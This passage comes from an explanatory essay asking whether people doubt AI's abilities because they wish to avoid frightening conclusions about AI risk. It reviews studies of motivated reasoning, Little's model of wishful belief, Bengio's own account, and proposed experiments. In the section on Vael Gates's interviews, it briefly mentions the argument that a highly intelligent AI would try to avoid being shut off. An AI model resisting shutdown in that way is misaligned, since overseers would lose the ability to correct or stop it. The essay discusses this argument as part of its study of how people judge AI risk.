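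Ten speakers did argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This was one of the optimists' main replies, but most of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk that the study counted rested on other arguments, such as the claim that designed machines will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Koçak and colleagues note that the institute's adversarial collaboration also found little conflict over values. However, one host chose all the guests, and the pairs are artificial. Some pairs compare a forecast from 2018, before ChatGPT existed, with one from 2026, and two people who sound far apart in such a pair might have agreed if they had spoken in the same year.

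## How could a wish to avoid a conclusion change what someone believes about AI's abilities?

Psychologists have long studied how people's wishes influence which arguments they find convincing. Most of this research was on topics such as exam results, gun control and climate change, so applying the findings to AI is an extrapolation.

### Belief within the limits of plausibility

Early researchers assumed that people believe some things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that the results of every experiment meant to prove this could be explained by ordinary reasoning instead. For example, a student who had done well before could reasonably blame a bad grade on bad luck.

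Ziva Kunda, a psychologist at Princeton, answered the critics by describing how a wish could change a belief. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she distinguishes two goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In experiments she reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew they would have to justify them before they saw the evidence. Accuracy goals don't always help, though. In one study, irrelevant information swayed people more if they expected to defend their predictions.

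In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search selectively for support. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her successes more readily than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite, so she feels objective. Still, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike.

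Someone who would like the warnings about AI to be wrong may think first of a chatbot's silly mistakes and only later, if at all, of AI's results in mathematics. She may also develop a theory that a program trained to predict words can never plan. The mistakes are real and the theory may be right. But if she has watched a chatbot write a decent essay, she will find it hard to believe that chatbots can't write one. A wish can therefore influence a forecast for 2050 much more than it can influence an opinion about what AI does today.

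### Harder questions for unwelcome arguments

A wish can also change how carefully people check what they read. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students gave their opinions on gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, while a computer secretly timed their reading. They were told to set their feelings aside, and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

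The students still tended to rate arguments for their own side as stronger. On average they spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. But students with strong opinions, and those who did best on a quiz about politics, spent 25 to 50% longer on them. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. They wrote more about opposing arguments, and the extra thoughts were nearly all criticisms. When students could choose which arguments to read, the most knowledgeable chose 70 to 75% of them from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions mostly ended up with more extreme views, although the arguments they rated were balanced.

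A doubter who spends an evening looking for flaws in one of METR's charts of AI progress may well find real ones. Those flaws count against the chart whatever her motive for looking. But she is biased if she accepts a chart that shows progress slowing without checking it as carefully.

Taber and Lodge also give a defense of such uneven scrutiny. A person who has thought about an issue for years has some reason to trust their own conclusions more than a new argument, especially one chosen by political opponents. Similarly, someone who has watched AI companies exaggerate can reasonably check their next announcement with extra care. The defense fails if she interprets everything she reads to fit what she already thinks, because then nothing could change her mind.

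The experiments have limits as evidence about AI. All the participants were students at one university, and the most knowledgeable may also have cared more about politics. The students were defending opinions they already held, whereas someone who avoids a frightening conclusion about AI may have had no opinion before hearing the warning.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

The closest tested parallel to wishful doubt about AI is solution aversion, or doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy it seems to call for. Campbell and Kay tested the idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014) with four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st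 century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated a free-market policy, such as one relying on new green technology.

When the policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% when it was a market solution. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' answers. In the crime study, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down the problem of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So people on both the left and the right showed the effect when they disliked the remedy.

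Two other experiments found something similar. In *Not My Pandemic*, which had 438 participants, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the text emphasized government regulation. Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the text emphasized market solutions, although that is an opinion about a policy rather than about the size of the danger. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment Kahan ran with colleagues on geoengineering, the use of technology to cool the planet. People who favored free markets rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger after reading about geoengineering. People suspicious of markets found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits on emissions.

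Honest reasoning could also explain these results. A reader who sees a carbon tax proposal next to a temperature forecast may guess that an activist wrote both, and it is sensible to trust a forecast less when its source seems to have an agenda. Campbell and Kay also wanted larger samples, according to Duke Today.

People propose pauses, bans and treaties to reduce AI risk, which gives those who dislike government control a motive to doubt the danger. The climate experiment suggests that this motive can lead people to doubt the forecast itself. Republicans who disliked the tax could have accepted the predicted warming and said it would do little harm, just as someone could accept that AI will be powerful but deny that it will be dangerous. But they were asked only about temperature. The experiment therefore shows that disliking a remedy can make people doubt a forecast, but not that they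 would rather doubt the forecast than another part of the argument, such as the harm.

### Trading appeal against plausibility

Little's model addresses exactly that choice. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, a paper by a political scientist at Berkeley, assumes that a person settles on the conclusion x that gives the highest value of

log f(x) + v(x)

What a person believes can depend on how plausible each conclusion would be to someone who had weighed the evidence correctly, and on how much the person would like to believe it. If she would like to believe every conclusion equally, she believes the most plausible one. If only her wishes matter, she believes the conclusion she likes most. Most people would fall in between, as Kunda thought.

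When the plausible values of x form a bell curve, the result is simple:

distortion = v′ × σ²

The distortion is the distance between the conclusion she reaches and the one the evidence best supports. The strength of her wish is v′, the extra appeal of moving x up by one unit. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the evidence leaves her. A mild wish can distort her conclusion more when there is hardly any evidence than a strong wish does when the evidence has nearly settled the question.

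The model also covers beliefs that a person doesn't care about for their own sake. Little's example is a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she abused her office. He doesn't particularly want to think the newspaper is biased, but he comes to think so because its bias would make her innocence more plausible. Little calls his belief about the politician a core belief and his belief about the newspaper an auxiliary one. The auxiliary belief shifts by v′ × Cov, where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the evidence ties the two beliefs together. In the same way, someone who wants AI risk to be low might come to believe that benchmarks are meaningless or that warnings from AI companies are advertising.

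The model is theoretical, and the paper has no new data to test it. Little presents it as a single framework for many known findings and doesn't claim that it explains any of them better than existing accounts do. He also doesn't assume that people consciously do the calculation.

### Which belief gives way?

Suppose someone doesn't want to believe that catastrophe is likely. An honest reading of the evidence would lead her to put the chance of powerful AI at 30%, and the risk of catastrophe if it arrives at 30% too. If there is no risk without powerful AI, her total risk is 9%. She wants the total to be low but has no preference about either of the estimates behind it.

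As before, logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Suppose she is fairly sure of one figure, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in base-10 logarithms (a factor of about 1.4 either way), and much less sure of the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a factor of about 3). Suppose too that her uncertainties about the two figures are unrelated and that her wish has a strength of 2, so v falls by 2 for every tenfold rise in the total risk. By Little's formula, her wish then lowers the logarithm of each figure by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

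The firm belief shifts by 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045, which multiplies the figure by 0.90. The weak belief shifts by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which multiplies the figure by 0.32.

| | Honest estimate | Weak evidence on capability | Weak evidence on conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of powerful AI | 30% | 9.5% | 27% |
| Risk if it arrives | 30% | 27% | 9.5% |
| Total risk | 9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The total falls equally far in both cases, but nearly all of the change is in the belief with weaker evidence. The estimates she settles on are still 58% as plausible as her honest ones, so she may never suspect that a wish influenced them. To lower the total to 2.6% by changing only the firm belief, she would have to accept estimates about 1/700 as plausible as her honest ones.

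Whether a wish for AI risk to be low makes someone doubt AI's abilities depends on what she knows. A person who follows AI closely has seen years of measurements of what it can do, but nobody has seen how a machine more capable than people behaves. Her wish should therefore mostly lower her estimate of how dangerous such a machine would be. Someone who hears about AI only now and then has little evidence about its abilities, so her wish could easily turn into doubt about them. As that evidence accumulates, people with the same wish should shift from doubting AI's abilities to doubting its danger.

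The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration strongly expected powerful AI but saw very little risk in it. The model implies that well-informed people who wish to avoid a conclusion would give answers like these. However, people who honestly believe that humanity can control powerful AI would give the same answers.

The result changes if the two uncertainties are related. Suppose she thinks that if AI turns out to be easy to build, it will probably also be easy to understand and steer. I'll assume a correlation of −0.5 between her two estimates for illustration. If her evidence about the conditional risk is weak, her estimate of that risk falls from 30% to about 11%, while her estimate of the chance of powerful AI *rises* slightly, from 30% to 32%. So a wish to avoid the thought of catastrophe can make a person expect slightly more from AI.

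Little's formula implies that people bend their beliefs less when they have more evidence, which seems to clash with Taber and Lodge's finding that the most knowledgeable students were the most biased. But the quiz in those experiments covered politics in general, asking, for example, what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. A student could get full marks and know little about whether gun laws work. The knowledgeable students probably also had stronger wishes and were better at thinking of objections. If the same is true of beliefs about AI, a clever person who knows a lot about something else may be especially good at explaining away AI's progress.

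### When a wrong belief costs nothing

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, gives a different account, in which people protect their standing with others rather than their peace of mind. It begins with Bayes' theorem in the form

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much better the evidence fits a claim than a rival claim. Someone who wants the truth judges that ratio on the merits, while someone with confirmation bias lets her existing opinion determine it. In what Kahan calls politically motivated reasoning, people give evidence whatever weight keeps their beliefs in line with their group's.

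In one of Kahan's experiments, people saw the credentials of distinguished scientists and judged whether each was an expert on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Half read that a scientist considered the risk high, and half that the same scientist considered it low. Participants tended to accept him as an expert when he agreed with their group. Kahan also cites experiments on nanotechnology, a subject on which most people had no opinion. People who read about its risks and benefits divided along the same lines as on other technologies. Confirmation bias can't explain this, because they had no earlier belief to confirm. Something similar could happen with AI, which is a newer subject for many people than climate change.

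Kahan thinks it can be "perfectly rational" for an individual to believe what her group believes. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change have almost no effect on the climate or on policy, but disagreeing with her friends about it can hurt her a lot. The same goes for most people's opinions about superintelligence, since a schoolteacher who is wrong about it won't change what OpenAI builds.

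Little's model can represent this as a case where the person cares less about being right. If the person in the example cared half as much about accuracy, both distortions would double. The firmer figure would fall from 30% to 24%, the weaker one from 30% to 3%, and the combined figure from 9% to 0.7%.

Kahan's account differs from the accusation of "phony comfort" because it doesn't depend on fear. A person who doubts AI because her friends do needn't be frightened of anything, so telling her that she is in denial would miss the cause. The account also applies more narrowly, only to opinions that have become a sign of belonging to a group. Opinions about AI's abilities may not be one yet, since people on the left disagree about them. The account fits legislators and AI researchers less well, because their beliefs do affect what happens, but they can still be biased. Kahan accepts evidence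 that expert scientists sometimes judge findings by whether they like them, and he warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* against seeing this habit only in people who disagree with us.

### What each motive implies

Not all the possible motives for AI skepticism lead to complacency, though critics of that skepticism often treat them as if they do. The table shows what each motive would incline a person to believe, if it could influence their beliefs.

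| Motive | View of AI's abilities | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Low, if evidence about them is thin | Low |
| Dislike of regulation | Low or high | Low |
| Dislike of AI firms | Low | High about present harm, low about extinction |
| Loyalty to a group | Whatever the group thinks | Whatever the group feels |
| Wish that human abilities be special | Low for art, understanding and judgment | Low about takeover, often high about work and culture |

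Fear is the motive that best fits the accusation, because a frightened person wants the total risk to be low and the worked example applies to her directly. But she can come to believe the risk is low without doubting AI's abilities, by deciding that engineers will solve the problem or that governments will step in.

Someone who dislikes regulation wants to believe that AI doesn't need it. They could believe this because they think AI is weak, or because they think it is powerful but safe. An investor or an executive at an AI company has good reason to prefer the second belief, because it also implies that the product is valuable. This motive therefore makes people less worried about AI risk without making them much more skeptical of AI's capabilities.

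Someone who resents AI companies would be glad to learn both that their products don't work and that they do terrible damage. She can believe both by thinking, like Marcus, that unreliable systems are dangerous, although he has arguments for that view that don't depend on resentment. Warnings of extinction are harder for her to accept because they imply that the companies have built something extraordinary. Paris Marx attributes such warnings to the industry's interests, a view that would appeal to her.

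Loyalty to friends can make people doubt AI or fear it, depending on whether those friends think it is a fraud or expect it to end the world.

Rosenberg was describing the wish that human abilities be special when he wrote about losing "cognitive supremacy". This wish should make people most skeptical that AI can match the abilities they are proudest of, such as writing, humor or moral judgment. Few people take pride in searching millions of lines of code for security flaws, so the wish gives them little reason to deny that AI can do it. Yet that ability matters far more than humor to whether AI could cause a disaster. Someone with this motive might insist that no machine will ever write a great novel and still accept that AI could shut down a power grid.

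## Can wishful doubt be told apart from honest doubt, and has it been found?

Someone who doubts AI's abilities because capable AI frightens her can hold the same opinion as someone who has weighed the evidence fairly, so her opinion alone doesn't reveal her motive. Her reaction to new evidence usually doesn't either.

### Honest readers who disagree

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model has done a month of programming without help. Anna, Ben and Carla each thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that any model could do this. Anna trusts the company and thinks it would make the announcement 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so by Bayes' theorem she should now be 90% sure. Ben has watched companies exaggerate, so he replaces her 10% with 60%, and he should be only 60% sure. Carla has as much reason as Anna to trust the company,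 but she hates the idea of machines this capable, and she ends up at 60% too.

Someone who sees only that Ben and Carla both went from 50% to 60% can't tell which of them reasoned fairly. Asking what they think of the company may not help. Carla may have come to distrust it because its dishonesty would suit her, like the reader in Little's example who decides that a newspaper is biased.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change has this weakness. In one experiment they discuss, people read that scientists agree humans are warming the planet. The message raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have resisted a conclusion they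 disliked, or they may have already had little faith in climate scientists, so the message gave them little reason to change their minds.

Even people who respond to a message by moving further from its position need not be irrational. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in which a former congressman urged government action on climate change. None of the messages raised their support for action, and three lowered it. Druckman and McGrath point out that if a listener thinks a speaker is well informed but has goals opposite to hers, she has good reason to do the reverse of what he recommends. People's choice of news is just as ambiguous, since someone may avoid a website because it would upset her or because she thinks it is unreliable.

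Druckman and McGrath conclude that researchers have little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. Anyone who wants to change a doubter's mind needs to know whether the doubt is honest or wishful, because Ben needs a source he can trust, which would do little for Carla. Druckman and McGrath also warn that fair-minded people can be wrong. A video promoting a climate conspiracy persuaded both liberals and conservatives, apparently because neither group recognized it as bad information. An honest doubter of AI may likewise be badly mistaken.

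Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, since honest readers could also have reacted as people did in the solution-aversion experiments.

One approach is to give people evidence whose reliability they know. Suppose a source that is right three times out of four reports that a claim is true. A reader who thought the claim 40% likely should now think it 67% likely, and researchers can measure how far the reader's answer is from 67%. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, used this kind of benchmark in two studies on political questions that divide Americans. Several earlier experiments had suggested that people who think more analytically are also more biased, but Tappin and his colleagues found little evidence for this. Participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with beliefs closer to the benchmark.

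Taber and Lodge found more bias in their most knowledgeable students, but had no such benchmark to compare them with. The findings of Tappin and colleagues are therefore a reason to doubt that clever people are especially prone to explain away AI's progress.

The reliability of real evidence about AI isn't known, so nobody can calculate how far Anna's or Ben's opinion should have moved. Even in the laboratory, people tend to revise their beliefs too little whatever the news is, which can hide a small effect of their wishes. In a paper on motivated reasoning, the economist Michael Thaler lists three experiments that found people learn more from good news than from bad, and five that found no such difference.

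### A message that should teach an honest person nothing

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided both difficulties by giving people messages from which an honest reasoner can learn nothing. One of his questions concerned crime under President Obama. Participants read that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, then guessed the figure for 2016. They had to give their median, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then told each participant either that the answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. Without knowing which, she had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

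A participant who has just given her median guess thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is above it, so she should expect True News to send the "greater" message half the time. Fake News sends it when the truth is below her guess, which she also expects half the time. Since she should think both sources are equally likely to send the message, it should not change her trust in the source. Her prior beliefs about crime and her opinion of Obama make no difference, because her guess already reflects them.

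In Thaler's model, a person judges the source by

new log odds = old log odds + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m₁ − m₀)

The odds are the odds that the message came from True News, and the likelihood ratio is how many times as likely True News is to send the message as Fake News. The appeal of the message being true is m₁, the appeal of its being false is m₀, and φ is how susceptible the person is to such wishes. In this experiment the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and only the last term can explain a systematic shift in trust toward one message.

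Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 with people in the United States, and 987 of them passed his attention and comprehension checks. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus. On nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, participants thought a message favoring their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message against it. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the country, participants trusted messages less than those favoring their party but more than those against it. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

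He also found that on political topics people trusted Fake News more than True News. A false message pushes a person further into her existing error, and if a wish helped cause that error, she will find the message attractive.

A gap of 9 points is modest. Centered on 50%, it is the difference between 54.5% and 45.5%, so the wish has about as much influence as evidence that favors one side by 1.2 to 1. One good test result would easily outweigh it. But a person who skewed their reading of ten pieces of news in a row by this amount, in the same direction, would end up with odds about six times too high.

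The same design would work for AI, though nobody seems to have tried it. Researchers would give an AI model 100 biology problems, unpublished so that participants couldn't look up its score, and record how many it solved. A participant whose median guess was 60 would then read either "more than 60" or "fewer than 60" and judge whether the message came from True News. An honest participant would trust both messages equally, whether she thought AI was brilliant or useless, because her guess already reflects that opinion. Someone who wanted AI to be weak would trust the "fewer" message more.

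A tilt toward "fewer" would show a wish for AI to be weak, but not whether that wish came from fear, pride or dislike of AI companies. To test for fear, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to read a credible warning that more capable AI might cause a catastrophe, and the other half to read a neutral text of the same length. If fear produces doubt, the tilt should be stronger among those who read the warning. Judging roughly from the precision of Thaler's results, a study of about 500 people answering ten such questions each could detect a difference half as large as his partisan gap.

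Even a clear result would apply only to doubts about what AI can do now, because no one can tell participants whether their guess about 2050 is too high or too low.

### When the order of the evidence matters

Researchers can test for motivated reasoning about forecasts by varying the order in which people receive information, because this test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem and learns two facts should reach the same belief whichever comes first, even if one fact changes the meaning of the other. A motivated reasoner's belief can depend on the order, because she can ignore inconvenient facts as they arrive if she already knows which conclusion she wants. If she finds that out later, she has already taken the facts in.

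Little, who also devised the model of wishful belief described earlier, and Nunnari used this difference in two experiments, reported in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025). In the first, 1,500 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, judged six real state ballot proposals, such as a Colorado measure to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, and the order in which they saw the politicians and the reason was random.

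The participants showed two habits that other researchers have taken for bias. They rated reasons that fitted their first opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the politicians' positions influenced their votes more than twice as much as a good reason did. Both habits are reasonable in people who sincerely think their own party supports better policies. If motivated reasoning were at work, the politicians' positions should have had more influence when participants saw them first. The estimated influence was slightly smaller in that case, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

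The second experiment left out the politicians and randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, those assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against. Among participants who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. People who knew they would argue in favor came to view the proposal more favorably as they read, which seems to account for about half of the difference between the two gaps.

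Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many people believe and arises mainly when people are arguing. Thaler's participants engaged in it without having to argue, perhaps because crime and racial discrimination are more emotional subjects than ranked-choice voting. If arguing is the main cause, the people most likely to distort the evidence about AI are those who debate it in public, whichever side they are on. Little and Nunnari also acknowledge that their method would miss a wish that shaped a person's starting opinion but not her handling of new evidence. They think hardly any method could detect this but say it does less harm, because people who treat new evidence fairly should eventually agree.

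### Bengio's doubts and Gates's interviews

In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio described something close to wishful doubt in himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Years earlier, he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

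When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and took the ones he found as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, and he then moved his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The motive Bengio describes has more to do with self-respect than with fear of dying. To accept the danger, he had to consider that his life's work might be destructive, which he told TIME in *Yoshua Bengio* was "very challenging psychologically". He thinks human nature leads people toward "finding comfort in reassuring arguments" instead. His account is the best direct evidence that an expert has found comfort in setting AI's risks aside by doubting its abilities.

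Bengio's account is weaker evidence that the wish caused the doubt. Before ChatGPT, a forecast of several decades was common among AI researchers, including those with no worries to suppress. Bengio gave up that forecast within months of seeing a system do what he hadn't expected, as an honest doubter would. He was also writing after he had changed his mind, when his earlier views may have looked more evasive than they had felt. He still had the wish after he lost the doubt, writing in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". This is consistent with Kunda's account of the limits on wishful belief.

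In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* explains that Gates presented some of the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked for the researchers' reactions. Three-quarters of them said at some point that advanced AI would eventually arrive, and 22% thought it never would. Those who accepted the arguments were very likely to expect advanced AI, but researchers who expected it were only somewhat more likely than others to accept the arguments.

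The arguments were about what a highly intelligent system would do, for example that it would try to avoid being shut off. Whether anyone will build such a system doesn't affect whether they are right. A researcher who rejected them because she expected no such system therefore confused the risk it would pose if built with the chance of its being built. She could have made this mistake without wishful thinking, since it is hard to reason about a machine one thinks impossible, and few people keep the two questions apart in conversation.

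Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that advanced AI would not happen, nine also gave a date for it, and at least some of them gave the date later in the conversation. If frightening arguments made people more doubtful, these researchers should have moved toward "never." But some may just have been agreeing with an interviewer who took the subject seriously, and the nine cases are weak evidence without a count of those who moved the other way. About five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

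### Experiments on how people judge AI

Several experiments have looked for bias in opinions of AI, though most have nothing to do with catastrophe. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 people to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same subject, one written by a person and the other by an AI. The researchers didn't reveal which was which, but at least 90% of participants recognized the AI's text. Participants with a low opinion of AI's reasoning tended to rate its text lower. People who preferred one text tended to list its strengths and overlook its weaknesses.

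Cun and colleagues call this a bias, but Ben could have given the same ratings as Carla. The researchers recorded people's opinions of AI without changing them, so participants may have formed those opinions by reading a lot of AI writing. Distrust was even an advantage here, because the AI's text cited studies that the AI had invented, and some readers who preferred it praised its evidence. A stronger experiment would show everyone the same text and tell a random half of them that an AI wrote it, though it would still test how people judge essays rather than how they judge AI's dangers.

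Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, surveyed 647 Americans about using chatbots to write messages. On average, participants thought 42.4% of Americans had ever done this, but only 34.0% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues. Yet 45.7% of the participants had done it in the previous two weeks. Many people would rather not think a friend's warm thank-you note came from a machine, which could explain the lower figure for people close to them. But friends rarely mention that they used a chatbot, and people who take online surveys may use chatbots more than their friends do.

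In the same study, participants read an email and gave their impressions of its sender. When the researchers didn't mention AI, participants judged him as favorably as when they knew he had written every word. They judged him less favorably when told he might have used a chatbot. This suggests that many of them hadn't thought of AI, because a reader determined to ignore the possibility would probably have kept ignoring it after a mild reminder. The study measured beliefs about how widely people use AI, not beliefs about its abilities or risks.

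*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave to a survey on AI risk at Harvard before and after an event where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 kept them the same. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

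These newcomers did not respond to a frightening argument by rejecting it. But they had chosen to attend an evening about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people eager to avoid the subject would probably have stayed home. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker, who is also one of the study's two authors. The survey also did not cover what people thought AI would be able to do, so it cannot show whether the talk changed their forecasts of capability or only their view of the danger.

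### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment designed to vary the threat of catastrophe or the proposed remedy and then measure belief in AI's abilities. Field's experiment with short warnings came close, but it was too small to settle much.

Other researchers have studied the opposite direction, whether seeing an AI as more capable makes it seem more threatening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments that varied how autonomous an AI seemed. Participants thought a more autonomous AI was more harmful, but they did not become more supportive of policies to restrain AI. These results don't show whether people who fear AI's dangers will deny its abilities.

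*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes two experiments that tested whether people who felt more threatened by an AI assistant expected it to perform worse. Participants imagined a workplace situation in which an assistant offered help either before they asked or only when asked. They then rated how well they expected it to perform, along with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". This is a good model for studying wounded pride, but the threat is much smaller than extinction, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to that fear. The researchers also measured the feeling of threat rather than controlling it directly, so people's existing low opinions of such assistants might have affected how threatened they said they felt.

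A direct test, also only a proposal, could borrow from Little and Nunnari. All participants would read the same mixed evidence about AI's progress. They would also read, either before or after it at random, that some experts want an international ban on superintelligence because it could destroy humanity. They would then estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be if it did. Honest readers should on average give the same answers in either order. If people who read about the danger first expected powerful AI later, that would suggest they had resisted the evidence of progress. If they gave the same dates but rated powerful AI as less dangerous, the wish would have influenced their belief about danger instead. Replacing the ban with a remedy participants liked, such as prizes for safety research, would show whether the danger or the remedy mattered more.

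Such an experiment would need a group that expected no threat, because people may remember best what they read first. It would also need participants who had not already made up their minds, because those who decided years ago that AI is hype would probably give the same answers in either order, whatever led them to that view.

### Questions to put to one person

Experiments like Thaler's detect wishful thinking only in the average of many people's answers, so no such test can prove that a particular person's doubt is wishful. An observer can still learn what someone's confidence depends on. Bengio asks both doubters and worriers with strong views, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

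A good first step is to ask, as Carlsmith does, how high the person would put the risk if powerful AI arrived. Suppose a man says he isn't worried because AI will never really reason. If he answers 40%, his calm depends almost entirely on his forecast, and it is fair to ask how he can be so sure of it. If he answers 0.1%, his doubts about AI's abilities hardly affect his view of the risk, as with most of the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and a long argument with him about benchmarks would be a waste of time. The matching question for someone who is very worried is how far her estimate would fall if AI stopped improving for ten years. Inconsistent answers show only that a person hasn't thought the matter through, which is true of most people.

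The observer can then ask which result would change the person's mind, by what date and by how much, and write down the answer along with the reasons that would justify rejecting the result. A skeptic might say that she will double her estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2050 if a model runs a small company for a year, unless people turn out to have been making the decisions. If they were, she can fairly reject the result. If she rejects it for a reason that she hadn't thought of, she may still be right, since nobody can foresee every flaw in a test. But if she finds a new reason to reject every result, each one is harder to believe than the last. If Bengio had listed in October 2022 the things that a system without deliberate reasoning could not do, he could have compared ChatGPT with the list instead of searching for whatever it got wrong.

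The last check is whether she examines welcome evidence as closely as unwelcome evidence. Asking her won't help, because people who scrutinize unevenly tend to feel objective. A better way is to describe how a study was done and hide what it found. For example, she could read how METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic using an index of easily checked tasks, then say how much she would trust an estimate that progress had nearly doubled in speed and how much she would trust an estimate that it hadn't changed. Her answers can differ. Such an index may overstate the real gain, which is a good reason to find "no change" more convincing than "nearly doubled". But she should be able to give that reason before she learns that the estimate was 1.9x.

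## Does skepticism about AI risk follow the same stages as climate skepticism?

People who accuse AI doubters of wishful thinking often compare them with climate deniers, as Rutger Bregman did when he listed the left's supposed retreats. On this view, doubters deny that something is happening until the evidence overwhelms them, then deny its cause, and finally deny that it does harm. A retreat in that order would be easier to observe than motives. Little's model of wishful belief also gives a reason to expect such a retreat, because it implies that doubts will shift from AI's abilities to its danger as evidence accumulates.

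### What climate skeptics actually did

The three positions come from the German climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf. His 2004 book chapter *Die Klimaskeptiker* distinguished trend skeptics, who deny that the planet is warming; attribution skeptics, who accept the warming but think its causes are natural; and impact skeptics, who think warming is harmless or even good. He was describing rival camps, not stages. SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf* page quotes his remark that the camps quarrel, "sometimes ferociously", on internet forums, so all three positions must have had supporters at the same time.

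In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues extended the list to five claims: climate change isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, it isn't bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or scientists are unreliable. They collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers who knew climate science sorted a sample of paragraphs by hand, and the researchers used these to train a program that sorted about 4.6 million paragraphs. The program found one of the five claims in about 515,000 of them.

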